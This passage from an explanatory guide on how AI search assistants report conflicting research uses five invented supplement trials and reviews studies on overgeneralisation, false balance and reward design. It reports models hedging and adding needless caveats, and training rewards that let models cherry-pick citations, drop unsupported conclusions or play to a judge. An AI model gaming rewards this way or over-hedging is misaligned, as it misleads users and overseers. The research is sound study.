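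Weighing also slows answers. A full systematic review takes far too long for a search assistant, averaging 67 weeks from registration to publication according to a figure Marshall and colleagues cite. But the stopping rule often allows an answer after a few trials, and a limited search may be good enough. Marshall and colleagues found that using only studies listed in PubMed would have changed the odds ratio by at least 20%, or lost all the data, in about 10% of meta-analyses. In a survey they cite, guideline developers and policymakers would typically accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer from a faster review. Their simulation assumed that a search would find every relevant study in PubMed, so a real search would do worse. In an emergency, or when little depends on the answer, the assistant should still put speed first, provided it calls its answer provisional.

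Some questions have no comparable studies to weigh. Even in medicine, Glasziou and colleagues found that 21 of the 200 reviews they sampled had trials that couldn't be pooled, and a question about why a particular war began has no trials at all. An assistant can still compare what sources support and where they conflict, but it has no effect sizes to put into the stopping rule, so it has to use judgement to decide when to stop. For a newly reported side effect, one well-documented case may be the only evidence, and the assistant should cite it as a single case.

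## How an answer can state the condition of the evidence

After finding, pooling and grading the five sleep trials, an assistant still has to describe them in a few sentences, and careless wording can waste that work. Here are three answers to "Does this supplement improve sleep?", all with accurate citations.

> Yes. In a randomised trial, people who took the supplement slept significantly better than people who took a placebo (trial A).

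> The evidence is mixed. Some research found a large improvement in sleep (trial A), while other research found no benefit (trial E).

> The supplement may make little or no difference to sleep (low certainty). In five randomised trials with about 1,400 people, the average benefit was very small (0.09 standard deviations), with a plausible range from slight harm to a benefit just large enough to matter (−0.06 to 0.25). One trial of 33 people found a large benefit, but the three largest trials found little or none. People could tell whether they were taking the supplement, which may have affected how they rated their sleep. I searched on 5 December 2026.

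To compare what readers would take from these answers, it helps to convert each effect into the chance that a random person on the supplement sleeps better than a random person on the placebo:

chance = Φ(effect / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, and a chance of 50% means no effect. A reader of the first answer would think that research has settled the matter. Trial A's effect of 0.80 gives a chance of 71%. A reader of the second answer would think that researchers are evenly split. Averaging the effects from trials A and E gives 0.39, which is more than four times the pooled effect and corresponds to a chance of 61%. The third answer's estimate gives a chance of 53%, with a range from 48% to 57%.

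The third answer is also much longer than the others, but each part is useful to the reader. Without the size of the effect, a reader can't tell a benefit worth paying for from a trivial one. The certainty shows how much to rely on that estimate. The number and kind of studies matter because "research shows" could refer to five trials or one case report. The sentence about the 33-person trial prepares the reader for an advertisement that cites that trial.

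An answer should also give the likely cause of a disagreement, if the assistant has grounds for one. Here chance could explain most of the spread, so blaming the dose would be a guess. Because evidence goes out of date, an answer that relies on a review should give the date of the reviewers' search as well as the date of the assistant's own. Otherwise someone reading an answer based on Mah and Pitre's magnesium review wouldn't know that the review's search ended in 2020.

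### Three meanings of "no evidence"

The statement "There is no evidence that the supplement works" could describe three different situations. Suppose, as before, that the smallest important effect is 0.2, and that none of the five trials enrolled children.

| What the assistant found | Example | Accurate wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of no important effect | Trial E (−0.18 to 0.14) | "The trial found little or no effect." |
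| No clear evidence of an effect | Trial D (−0.19 to 0.79) | "The trial was too small to show whether it works." |
| No studies | Children | "I found no trials in children." |

The pooled interval for all five trials also includes 0.2, which is one reason the third answer is worded "may make little or no difference" rather than "makes little or no difference".

On MedEvidence, models often answered "no difference" when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, which confuses the first two rows of the table. For the last row, "I found no trials" is safer than "there are no trials", because the assistant may have missed a paper behind a paywall or below a search tool's cut-off.

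### Words for certainty

The GRADE working group has standard phrases for combining the size of an effect with its certainty:

| Certainty | If there is a benefit | If there is little or no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | improves sleep | makes little or no difference |
| Moderate | probably improves sleep | probably makes little or no difference |
| Low | may improve sleep | may make little or no difference |
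| Very low | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain |

Words such as "slightly" or "greatly" then describe the size of the effect. This separates size from certainty, which people easily confuse, although "may greatly improve sleep" and "slightly improves sleep" are very different findings. But the scheme depends on readers knowing that "probably" is stronger than "may". If you asked a friend about the supplement, they might well say "probably not", which in GRADE's terms would overstate the certainty by one level.

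People interpret such words very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. David Budescu and colleagues later tested sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on people in 24 countries. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but readers typically took it to mean a much lower probability. Printing the number next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

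Expressing uncertainty in numbers also seems to do little harm to trust. In experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, giving a numerical range around an estimate reduced people's trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. A trial led by Nancy Santesso, which is closer to what an assistant does, gave 193 people in five countries either the usual plain-language summary of a Cochrane review or a new format with standard phrases and a table of numbers. Overall, 53% understood the benefits, harms and quality of the evidence with the new format, compared with 18% with the old one. The formats differed in several ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the standard phrases.

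An assistant can reasonably give the interval and the grade in GRADE's words, explaining the grade once: "low certainty, meaning that the true effect could be substantially different". The interval alone isn't enough because it doesn't reflect the problem with blinding.

### Claims that outgrow the study

Even a summary of a single trial can present its result as true of everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They checked whether the summaries dropped limits on who or what the result covers, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

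According to one abstract, the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, most of whom were on other treatment, but had no effect on body mass index. In Llama 3.3 70B's output, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. That wording left out the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and gave a general assurance of safety.

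Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a conclusion with at least one of the three features. Most models' summaries had many more:

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. They also report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, which is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its count was twice that of the abstracts.

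Human experts did better. Physicians had summarized the 100 full articles for other physicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in theirs (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The models might have done better in a comparison with university press offices, which may have stronger incentives to exaggerate.

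The test is strict because it depends on a claim's grammar, not on whether the evidence justifies the claim. A summary counted as too broad if it said that coffee "does not significantly increase" extra heartbeats when the abstract said that it "did not". Claims hedged with "may" or "suggests" could also count as too broad. By this standard, GRADE's phrases are too broad, since "may improve sleep" is in the present tense and mentions no participants.

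An assistant should describe a single study in the past tense and mention its participants: "In a trial of 33 people, those on the supplement slept better." It should save the present tense for conclusions about the body of evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee similarly suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to use the past tense. They also recommend a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's wording least random. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7.

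Companies have since replaced these models, and other evidence about tone is mixed. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit in which experts rated 250 answers from five chatbots in February 2025. The experts judged 49.6% problematic, and the chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats. The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the rate of problematic answers to ordinary questions is probably lower.

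By November 2026 at least one user had the opposite complaint. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) writes that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models constantly add caveats or small disagreements, even when the answer is simply yes or no. This is one person's impression, but a model can have both faults. It can present a small trial's finding as generally true and then add a caveat unrelated to the trial's weaknesses.

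### Kinds of conflict

How an answer should present a disagreement depends on why the sources disagree. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 questions, each with about nine Google results, and trained annotators sorted the questions into five types.

| Type | Questions | Example | Response called for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
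| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | Prefer the newest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source |

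With an ordinary prompt, five models (one tested both with and without extended reasoning) gave the right kind of response for 59% to 68% of the questions, according to an AI grader. When the researchers told the models the true type for each question, the rate rose by 24 percentage points on average. A real assistant has to work out the type itself, and the models identified it correctly for only 53% to 65% of the questions. Having a model predict the type before answering still raised the rate of right responses by 9 points on average.

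For Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, essentially all of the improvement came from questions with conflicting opinions and research. Its score on those questions rose from 36% to 73% when it predicted the type of conflict first, and to 88% when it was told the type. Without this help, the models often gave only one side or leaned heavily towards it. But predicting the type lowered Gemini's score on questions with no conflict from 78% to 75%. Cattan and colleagues read a sample of its failures and found that it often hedged on questions with a single correct answer.

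These gains show that models can change how they present a disagreement, but the taxonomy is a poor guide to reporting the five trials. It puts "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" in the same category as "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?", where the recommended response is a neutral summary. An assistant can weigh trials to answer the first question but not the second. An assistant that followed this rule for the sleep supplement would favour the second answer, "the evidence is mixed", over the third.

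Conflicting studies can fit any of the existing categories. If the supplement works in people with insomnia but not in people who sleep normally, the trials are complementary, and the answer should give both results. If later research has overturned a medical practice, the older studies resemble outdated information. A fabricated trial is misinformation. If none of these applies, as with the five trials, the assistant should first report a pooled or weighed conclusion and then explain the disagreement. This case needs a sixth category, for research that conflicts but can be weighed.

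### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as about equally well supported when they aren't. It can mislead people even if every sentence is true. In an experiment by the communication researchers Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke, people who read a "balanced" article about vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided, than people who read only that there was no link.

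Giving the numbers may not prevent this. The psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some people also saw a comment from each side, which made it harder for them to tell issues with strong agreement from issues that split the experts. So adding "one trial found a large benefit and three found little or none" to the second sleep answer might not fully correct it if the answer still gives the two sides equal space. It is better to give the overall conclusion first and then describe the exception in a sentence.

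Balance is still right for some questions. Whether a city should add fluoride to its water depends partly on how people value dental health against individual choice, so an assistant shouldn't present a pooled estimate as the answer. It can report the weight of evidence on tooth decay and then describe the disagreement about values. Avoiding false balance also doesn't mean always siding with the majority of papers, since a few large new trials can rightly outweigh forty old ones.

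### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty under the spec includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and it shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override.

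An earlier version, which OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, had more specific rules. On topics with several perspectives, the model should explain how well supported each view is and give it attention accordingly, which rules out the second sleep answer. It should express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. The October 2026 update dropped much of the detailed style guidance, so some of this wording may be gone. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the one before it and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

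The 2025 version also ranked possible outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works for a question about the population of Paraguay. It works less well for the supplement question, because an assistant can be almost sure that the evidence is of low certainty. In that case, "The trials don't settle it" is a confident right answer, but a grader or a user might mistake it for a hedge.

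Another of the 2025 rules required the model to use everyday phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless someone asked for them. That makes sense for a model's own confidence estimates, which are often badly calibrated, but applying the rule to a trial's confidence interval would be a mistake, because the interval is a fact about the trial. Saying "I think the supplement has little effect" also makes doubt that comes from the trials sound like the assistant's own.

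Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training and treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. It lists being "calibrated" as part of honesty, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude should express no more or less confidence than it has, and should base that confidence on evidence and sound reasoning even when official scientific bodies disagree. Claude should also give balanced information on questions that are really contested, but the constitution states that this doesn't justify false balance.

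Both companies ask for honesty about uncertainty and for balance that follows the evidence. Anthropic's rule more explicitly allows Claude to depart from an official consensus. That could help after a medical reversal, when guidelines may lag behind the trials. Departing from the consensus is riskier if the model has weighed the evidence badly, and an assistant that departs from a guideline should at least tell the reader what the guideline recommends.

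Neither company claims that its models fully meet these standards. OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s per cent on its Model Spec tests, and that they improved in honesty, among other areas. The tests cover the whole Model Spec, so the figure doesn't show how often a model describes conflicting studies correctly.

### Short answers and detail on request

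Too many caveats make the important ones harder to notice. If an assistant writes "may" about both this supplement and the link between smoking and lung cancer, the word no longer helps a reader tell weak evidence from strong. A caveat is worth including if it would change what a reader believes or does, which "more research is needed" usually wouldn't. "People could tell whether they were taking the supplement" would, because it is half the reason for the low grade. For high-certainty evidence, the assistant should just state the finding.

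Most people won't want 90 words about a sleep supplement, so the assistant could write, "It may make little or no difference to sleep. Five trials found a tiny average benefit, but the evidence is weak." It can put the interval, the table of trials, the reasons for the grade and the search date behind a link or offer them in a second message. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model with lengthy information about the side effects of its advice or actions should similarly give the key points first and a detailed record on request.

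A short answer still has to include anything that would reverse the reader's impression. Under the 2025 Model Spec, deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding counted as lying by omission. An assistant that has read all five trials can't answer "yes, according to a randomised trial" and mention the other four only if the reader asks. It can leave out the Hartung-Knapp interval, because a wider range around a tiny effect would not change what most people buy.

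## Training an assistant to weigh evidence

A developer can tell an assistant to pool trials, grade them and report the findings carefully, but instructions alone have had mixed results. MedEvidence's grading prompt lowered the best model's accuracy, and asking for accurate summaries made most models overgeneralise more. The alternative is to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. For research assistants, the reward has usually depended partly on whether the citations support the sentences.

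### Rewards for well-supported sentences

In an early example, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer from them. People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers 56% of the time over answers written by humans using the same browser.

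The people comparing answers relied on the quotations the model collected, so they didn't have to research each question themselves. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that this gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that people would find convincing, even if they didn't fairly reflect the evidence. The researchers suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, as in a debate.

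DeepMind's GopherCite had a similar weakness. For *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), human raters marked an answer as "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply, and as "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The reward model read only the quotation GopherCite had chosen, not the rest of the search results. If GopherCite had quoted trial A of the sleep supplement, the reward would have been the same whether or not trial E was also in the results.

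The best versions of GopherCite gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. But they did no better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues concluded that a claim can be supported by evidence and still be false.

More recent research agents still use rewards of this kind, alongside others. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to write long, cited answers. One of their rewards was:

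citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that are valid

A citation is valid if it points to a passage that the model really retrieved. The F1 for each claim combines two judgements by another language model, which are whether the cited passages support the claim (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether they are relevant to it (1 or 0):

F1 = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance)

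Suppose the model answers, "In a randomised trial, people who took the supplement slept significantly better than people who took a placebo", and cites the matching sentence in trial A. Support and relevance are both 1 and the citation is valid, so the model gets the maximum reward, 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

An answer that weighs all five trials can get a lower reward. Suppose it makes four claims. Three accurately repeat what a trial found, and the fourth concludes from the trials together that the supplement may make little or no difference, which no passage states. If the judge rates the cited passages as only partial support for this conclusion, the conclusion's F1 is 0.67 and the reward for the whole answer is 0.95. If the conclusion has no citation and the judge rates it as needing one, the reward is 0.85. The model could therefore raise its reward by leaving out the conclusion.

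The citation reward seems to have had little effect on DR Tulu itself. Shao and colleagues used it only for the first 650 training steps and got comparable results without it. Most of the gain came from a different reward.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. For DR Tulu, a judge model marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault:

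score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

A rubric for the sleep question might give one point each for reporting that the largest trials found little or no benefit and for saying that certainty is low, and subtract one for treating a single small trial as decisive. If the total is divided by the two points available, an answer that cites only trial A would score −0.5, and a good answer based on all five trials would score 1. A rubric can therefore reward weighing evidence, but its writer has to weigh the trials first.

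GPT-4.1 wrote most of the rubrics used to train DR Tulu. It based the first criteria for each question on web search results. During training, it compared several of DR Tulu's answers and the passages behind them, then added criteria that separated the better answers from the worse ones. This could help with one-sided searches, because if one attempt found trial E, GPT-4.1 could add a criterion that rewarded later attempts for mentioning it. Negative criteria can also penalise tricks, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look perfect.

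However, if every attempt found only trial A, GPT-4.1 would have nothing to compare it with and might reward answers for reporting the large benefit. The training program also drops any added criterion on which all the answers get the same mark, so a criterion that required answers to mention the largest trials would be dropped if none of them did.

Training with rubrics raised DR Tulu's average score on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research scored 64.9. The criteria added during training accounted for up to 2 points of the gain. Scores on these tests depend more on coverage and good citations than on reaching the same conclusion as a careful review. Shao and colleagues list selective citation and biased synthesis among the risks of systems like DR Tulu.

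### Scoring rules that reward the true probability

A rubric depends on a judge's opinion. If people can later observe whether a claim is true, the reward can instead compare that outcome with the probability the model stated. The Brier score, used earlier for replication forecasts, does this. For a single claim, it is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better.

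Suppose the true probability is q. The expected score is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

= (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared term is smallest when p equals q. The model therefore gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

If a claim has a 50% chance of replicating, a model that assigns it a 50% probability scores 0.25 whether or not it replicates. A model that assigns it 90% scores 0.01 if the claim replicates and 0.81 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.41.

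Some rewards that look similar encourage exaggeration. Suppose the penalty were simply the distance between p and the outcome, and a claim had a 60% chance of being true. The average penalty would be 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%. A reward for correct yes-or-no answers has a related problem, since a model gets the same reward for "yes" whether it is 55% or 95% sure.

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its actual probability estimates, but it doesn't ensure that the model can tell true claims from false ones. A model that can't do so scores best by always stating the base rate, which makes it well calibrated. To judge whether training has taught a model to weigh evidence, researchers therefore need to measure calibration separately from discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones.

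### EDB-Bio and Ibis0

In October 2026, researchers at the company Edison Scientific published a large experiment of this kind in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues). They built EDB-Bio, a set of 96,000 biological hypotheses from published data. The hypotheses concern whether a drug changes a gene's activity in certain cancer cells, whether cancer cells need a gene to grow, and whether a genetic variant affects a trait.

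For each hypothesis, the researchers hid the result that tested it directly. They showed the model up to 16 other results, some closely related and some irrelevant, and asked it for the probability that the hidden result supported the hypothesis. In part of the study, they revealed the evidence one result at a time and asked again after each one. They chose the hypotheses so that half were supported.

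One hypothesis was that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, increases the activity of a particular gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence included a lung cancer line in which the drug lowered the gene's activity and a skin cancer line in which the drug raised it by a similar amount. The hidden result showed an increase, but the evidence didn't justify a confident prediction.

The researchers measured how much each result moved a model with the weight of evidence:

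weight = log(odds after the result) − log(odds before it)

The weight of a result is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the number by which the result multiplies the odds. The researchers reported it in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm. A result that moves a model from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, so its weight is 3 decibans. A result that moves it from 50% to 91% multiplies the odds by ten, so its weight is 10 decibans.

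Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, on the hypotheses and called the resulting models Ibis0. One version gives a probability immediately, and another writes out its reasoning first. They rewarded both with 1 minus the Brier score. A third version, the classifier, produces a number directly instead of writing it as text. They trained it with cross-entropy, another proper scoring rule.

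| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Qwen3, untrained, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.033 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 |

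AUROC, here on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how well the stated probabilities separate supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Calibration error is the average gap between those probabilities and how often the hypotheses were supported.

In tests in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were so inaccurate that always answering 50% would have given a better Brier score. Training fixed most of this inaccuracy, and the classifier also ranked hypotheses better than either frontier model.

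Much of the frontier models' disadvantage came from poorly calibrated probabilities. When the researchers adjusted each model's probabilities with a two-parameter formula, fitted on hypotheses with known outcomes, Claude Opus 5's Brier score improved from 0.277 to 0.200. That closed about three-quarters of its gap with the classifier, although the same adjustment also improved the classifier's score slightly, to 0.171. A developer with a few hundred past outcomes of the right kind could try this before paying for training.

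The classifier's score also overstates how well it weighs evidence. On the genetic hypotheses, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before seeing any evidence, and seeing all 16 results raised that by only 5 percentage points. For 53% of the genetic test hypotheses, the hidden result had also appeared as evidence in the training data. Removing such hypotheses from all three fields changed the average Brier scores of the Ibis0 models by at most 0.005, so memorisation can't explain much of the gain.

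To see whether the training carried over to new subjects, the researchers trained classifiers on two of the three fields and tested them on the third. The classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in discrimination. They did better than always guessing 50% when the unseen field was the genes that cancer cells need (0.234), but not when it was the drugs (0.254) or the genetic variants (0.299). Even the calibration gain may be partly artificial, because half of the hypotheses were supported in every field, and a classifier could learn that from any two of them. An assistant trained on medical trials might therefore give more cautious probabilities about economics without being any better at spotting which economic findings will hold up.

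Good probabilities can also help an assistant decide what to look up next. In another test, each system chose which of 16 hidden experimental results to reveal. The best frontier model's first choice reduced uncertainty by 0.062 bits on average, where one bit is the difference between 50:50 and certainty. Another system used Ibis0 to estimate how each experiment's possible results would change its probability, then picked the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. It gained 0.155 bits, about 2.5 times as much. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when simply asked to choose, so the improvement depended on the calculation. A search assistant could use a similar calculation to decide whether to look for a larger trial or a review.

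### Underconfidence and overreaction

Igoe and colleagues describe the untrained models as underconfident, which seems to contradict the tests on health questions. Han and colleagues, for example, found that Qwen3-8B was nearly 100% confident in opposite answers depending on which web page came first.

"Underconfident" here means only that the models gave too low a probability that the hypotheses were supported. A model that gives 20% isn't necessarily hedging, because it is also giving an 80% probability that the hypothesis is wrong. Low probabilities may have been a reasonable starting point, since only about 9% to 10% of results are positive in the original data on drugs and on the genes that cancer cells need. If the evidence triples the odds, a model that starts from 10% should end at 25%, while a model that starts from 50% should end at 75%. The first model would look badly underconfident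 on EDB-Bio even though it had weighed the evidence perfectly.

Claude Opus 5's results fit this explanation. Its Brier scores were 0.338 and 0.292 in those two fields, but 0.202 for the genetic variants, which came from a catalogue of mostly positive findings. The explanation can't be complete, though, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and worsened their discrimination.

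The untrained models also overreacted to individual results, which is closer to what happened on health questions. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each update with how much the chance of being right changed. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means they are too large. Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13 when it answered immediately, so its updates were about eight times too large. The frontier models did better but still overreacted. Random variation in the models' written probabilities makes the overreaction look somewhat larger than it is.

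Training raised the slope to 0.89 for the version of Ibis0 that answers immediately, but only to 0.41 for the classifier, even though the classifier had a better Brier score. The classifier was also less consistent. The combined weight of a supporting and an opposing result should equal the sum of their separate weights, but the classifier's differed by 4.2 decibans, compared with less than 1 for the other two versions.

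An assistant could therefore start out too sceptical and still be swayed too much by the next study it reads. Training it to sound either more confident or less confident would fix at most one of these faults. When trials report effect sizes, having the assistant calculate the pooled estimate is safer than relying on it to update its view correctly after each trial.

### Training on worked reasoning

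Developers can also show a model how to reason. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on worked examples. They used 943 examples for training and validation and another 736 for testing. In each training example, the model first labels every retrieved document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant, and notes its key fact. It then picks one of Cattan and colleagues' five types of conflict. Finally, it writes a cited answer or declines because the evidence is insufficient.

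Training most clearly improved the models' decisions about when to decline to answer. The researchers measured this with an F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless refusals. Untrained models scored at most 0.429 with any of three prompts, while all trained models scored at least 0.826. However, all 128 test questions that called for a refusal came from an earlier dataset that also supplied refusals for training, so the models may have partly learned to recognise that kind of question.

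The trained models also needed less instruction. With a 40-word prompt, 79% to 86% of their claims had a supporting document and cited it, compared with 3% to 11% for the untrained models. That prompt didn't explain how to cite documents, which put the untrained models at a disadvantage. With a detailed prompt, their rate rose to between 62% and 85%.

Training did not reliably help the models reach the correct answer when there was one. They did better after training in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Mishra and colleagues mostly taught the models when to answer and how to show support for their answers, rather than which side of a disagreement to believe.

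The written reasoning seemed to help. Two of the models did worse on every measure with the short prompt when the researchers trained them on the same questions and answers without the reasoning. But the models trained with reasoning also trained on 3% to 6% more examples and wrote about ten times as much. On EDB-Bio, by contrast, the version of Ibis0 that reasoned first did slightly worse than the one that answered immediately. Free-form reasoning may add little when the task is to produce a probability, while a fixed sequence of steps gives a model something specific to learn.

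These particular steps aren't enough for weighing trials. A document's quality label came from its web address, and none of the steps covered sample size or blinding. For the sleep supplement, a better worked example would list each trial's participants, effect, standard error and main flaws, then give the pooled estimate and the reasons for the grade. A program could check the numbers against the papers and redo the arithmetic. This would catch some cases where a model's answer doesn't follow from its reasoning.

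### Choosing what counts as the right answer

Each of these methods needs answers to treat as correct. For medicine, the obvious choice is the conclusions of systematic reviews, since experts have already weighed the studies and thousands of reviews exist. A model's easiest shortcut would be to find the review, or a news story about it, and copy the conclusion. Developers can block those pages during training, as clean-room tests do, and limit the search to studies that the reviewers could have found. They can also remove the largest trial or reverse its result. If the model still gives the same answer, it has probably memorised the review.

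Training on reviews also rewards hedging. If 70% of the reviews in the training set found the evidence uncertain, a model could match 70% of them by always calling the evidence uncertain. Developers can include more questions with firm answers and require good scores on both firm and uncertain questions. But as EDB-Bio shows, probabilities that suit a balanced set will be wrong where most claims are false, so developers would need to recalibrate the model afterwards on an ordinary mix of questions.

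A later trial is a more independent target than a review, which can be wrong, as the early meta-analyses of ivermectin were. Developers can show the model only the earlier studies, ask for the probability that the next large trial will find an important benefit, and reward it for a low Brier score. Suppose the model has read trials A to D of the sleep supplement and must predict whether trial E's estimate will be above 0.2. If all five trials measured the same true effect, pooling the first four gives a probability of about 25%, while trial A alone gives about 95%. Trial E found −0.02, so the Brier scores are 0.06 for pooling and 0.91 for relying on trial A, and the model that weighed all four trials gets the higher reward.

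A model can answer correctly by remembering the later trial instead of weighing the earlier evidence. The safest questions come from trials that finished after the model's training data ended, but there are few of these and their results can take years. Choosing trials from a registry before anyone knows the results also prevents developers from picking only famous reversals, which would teach the model to distrust every established treatment.

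Replication results cover fields with few systematic reviews, but even SCORE retested only 274 claims. That is very little training data, so a model could easily learn superficial patterns, such as which journals or topics have higher replication rates. It could also look well calibrated by assigning about 50% to every claim. Developers should test it on fields left out of training and check whether it gives higher probabilities to the claims that replicated. With so few outcomes, it seems better to use most of them for recalibration and testing than for training. A successful replication also can't rule out confounding, so the model would still need to learn about study quality from other sources.

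Expert rubrics can cover what a single outcome leaves out, such as whether an answer gives the size of the effect and explains why the trials disagree. They are expensive, and a model can collect points by mentioning every likely criterion without connecting any of them to its conclusion. It can also learn to suit the judge's preferences. Shao and colleagues found that the versions of DR Tulu with the highest training rewards weren't always the best on outside tests, and they suspect this was part of the reason. A second judge that the model never trained against can reveal the problem, especially if experts check some of its marks. The rubrics should also deduct points for needless caveats, such as "the evidence is uncertain" in an answer about whether smoking causes lung cancer.

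These targets are probably best used for different purposes. Reviews can provide most of the training examples, later trials can train the model's probability estimates, and expert rubrics can train its wording. Accurate citations should be a condition for any reward, so that a model can't make up for a poor conclusion with a well-chosen quotation.

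## Testing whether answers match the evidence

Developers can reward a model for weighing evidence during training, but they still need separate tests to find out whether it does. The most common tests check only the citations. The earlier answer that the sleep supplement works would pass such a test because it accurately cited trial A, one of the five invented trials.

| Test | What the tester needs | Result |
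| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the source exist? | The link | Pass |
| Does the source support the sentence? | The sentence and the source | Pass |
| Does the answer match the body of evidence? | All the relevant studies, or a good review of them | Fail |

The answer fails the third test because the five trials together don't show that the supplement works.

### Checking the citations

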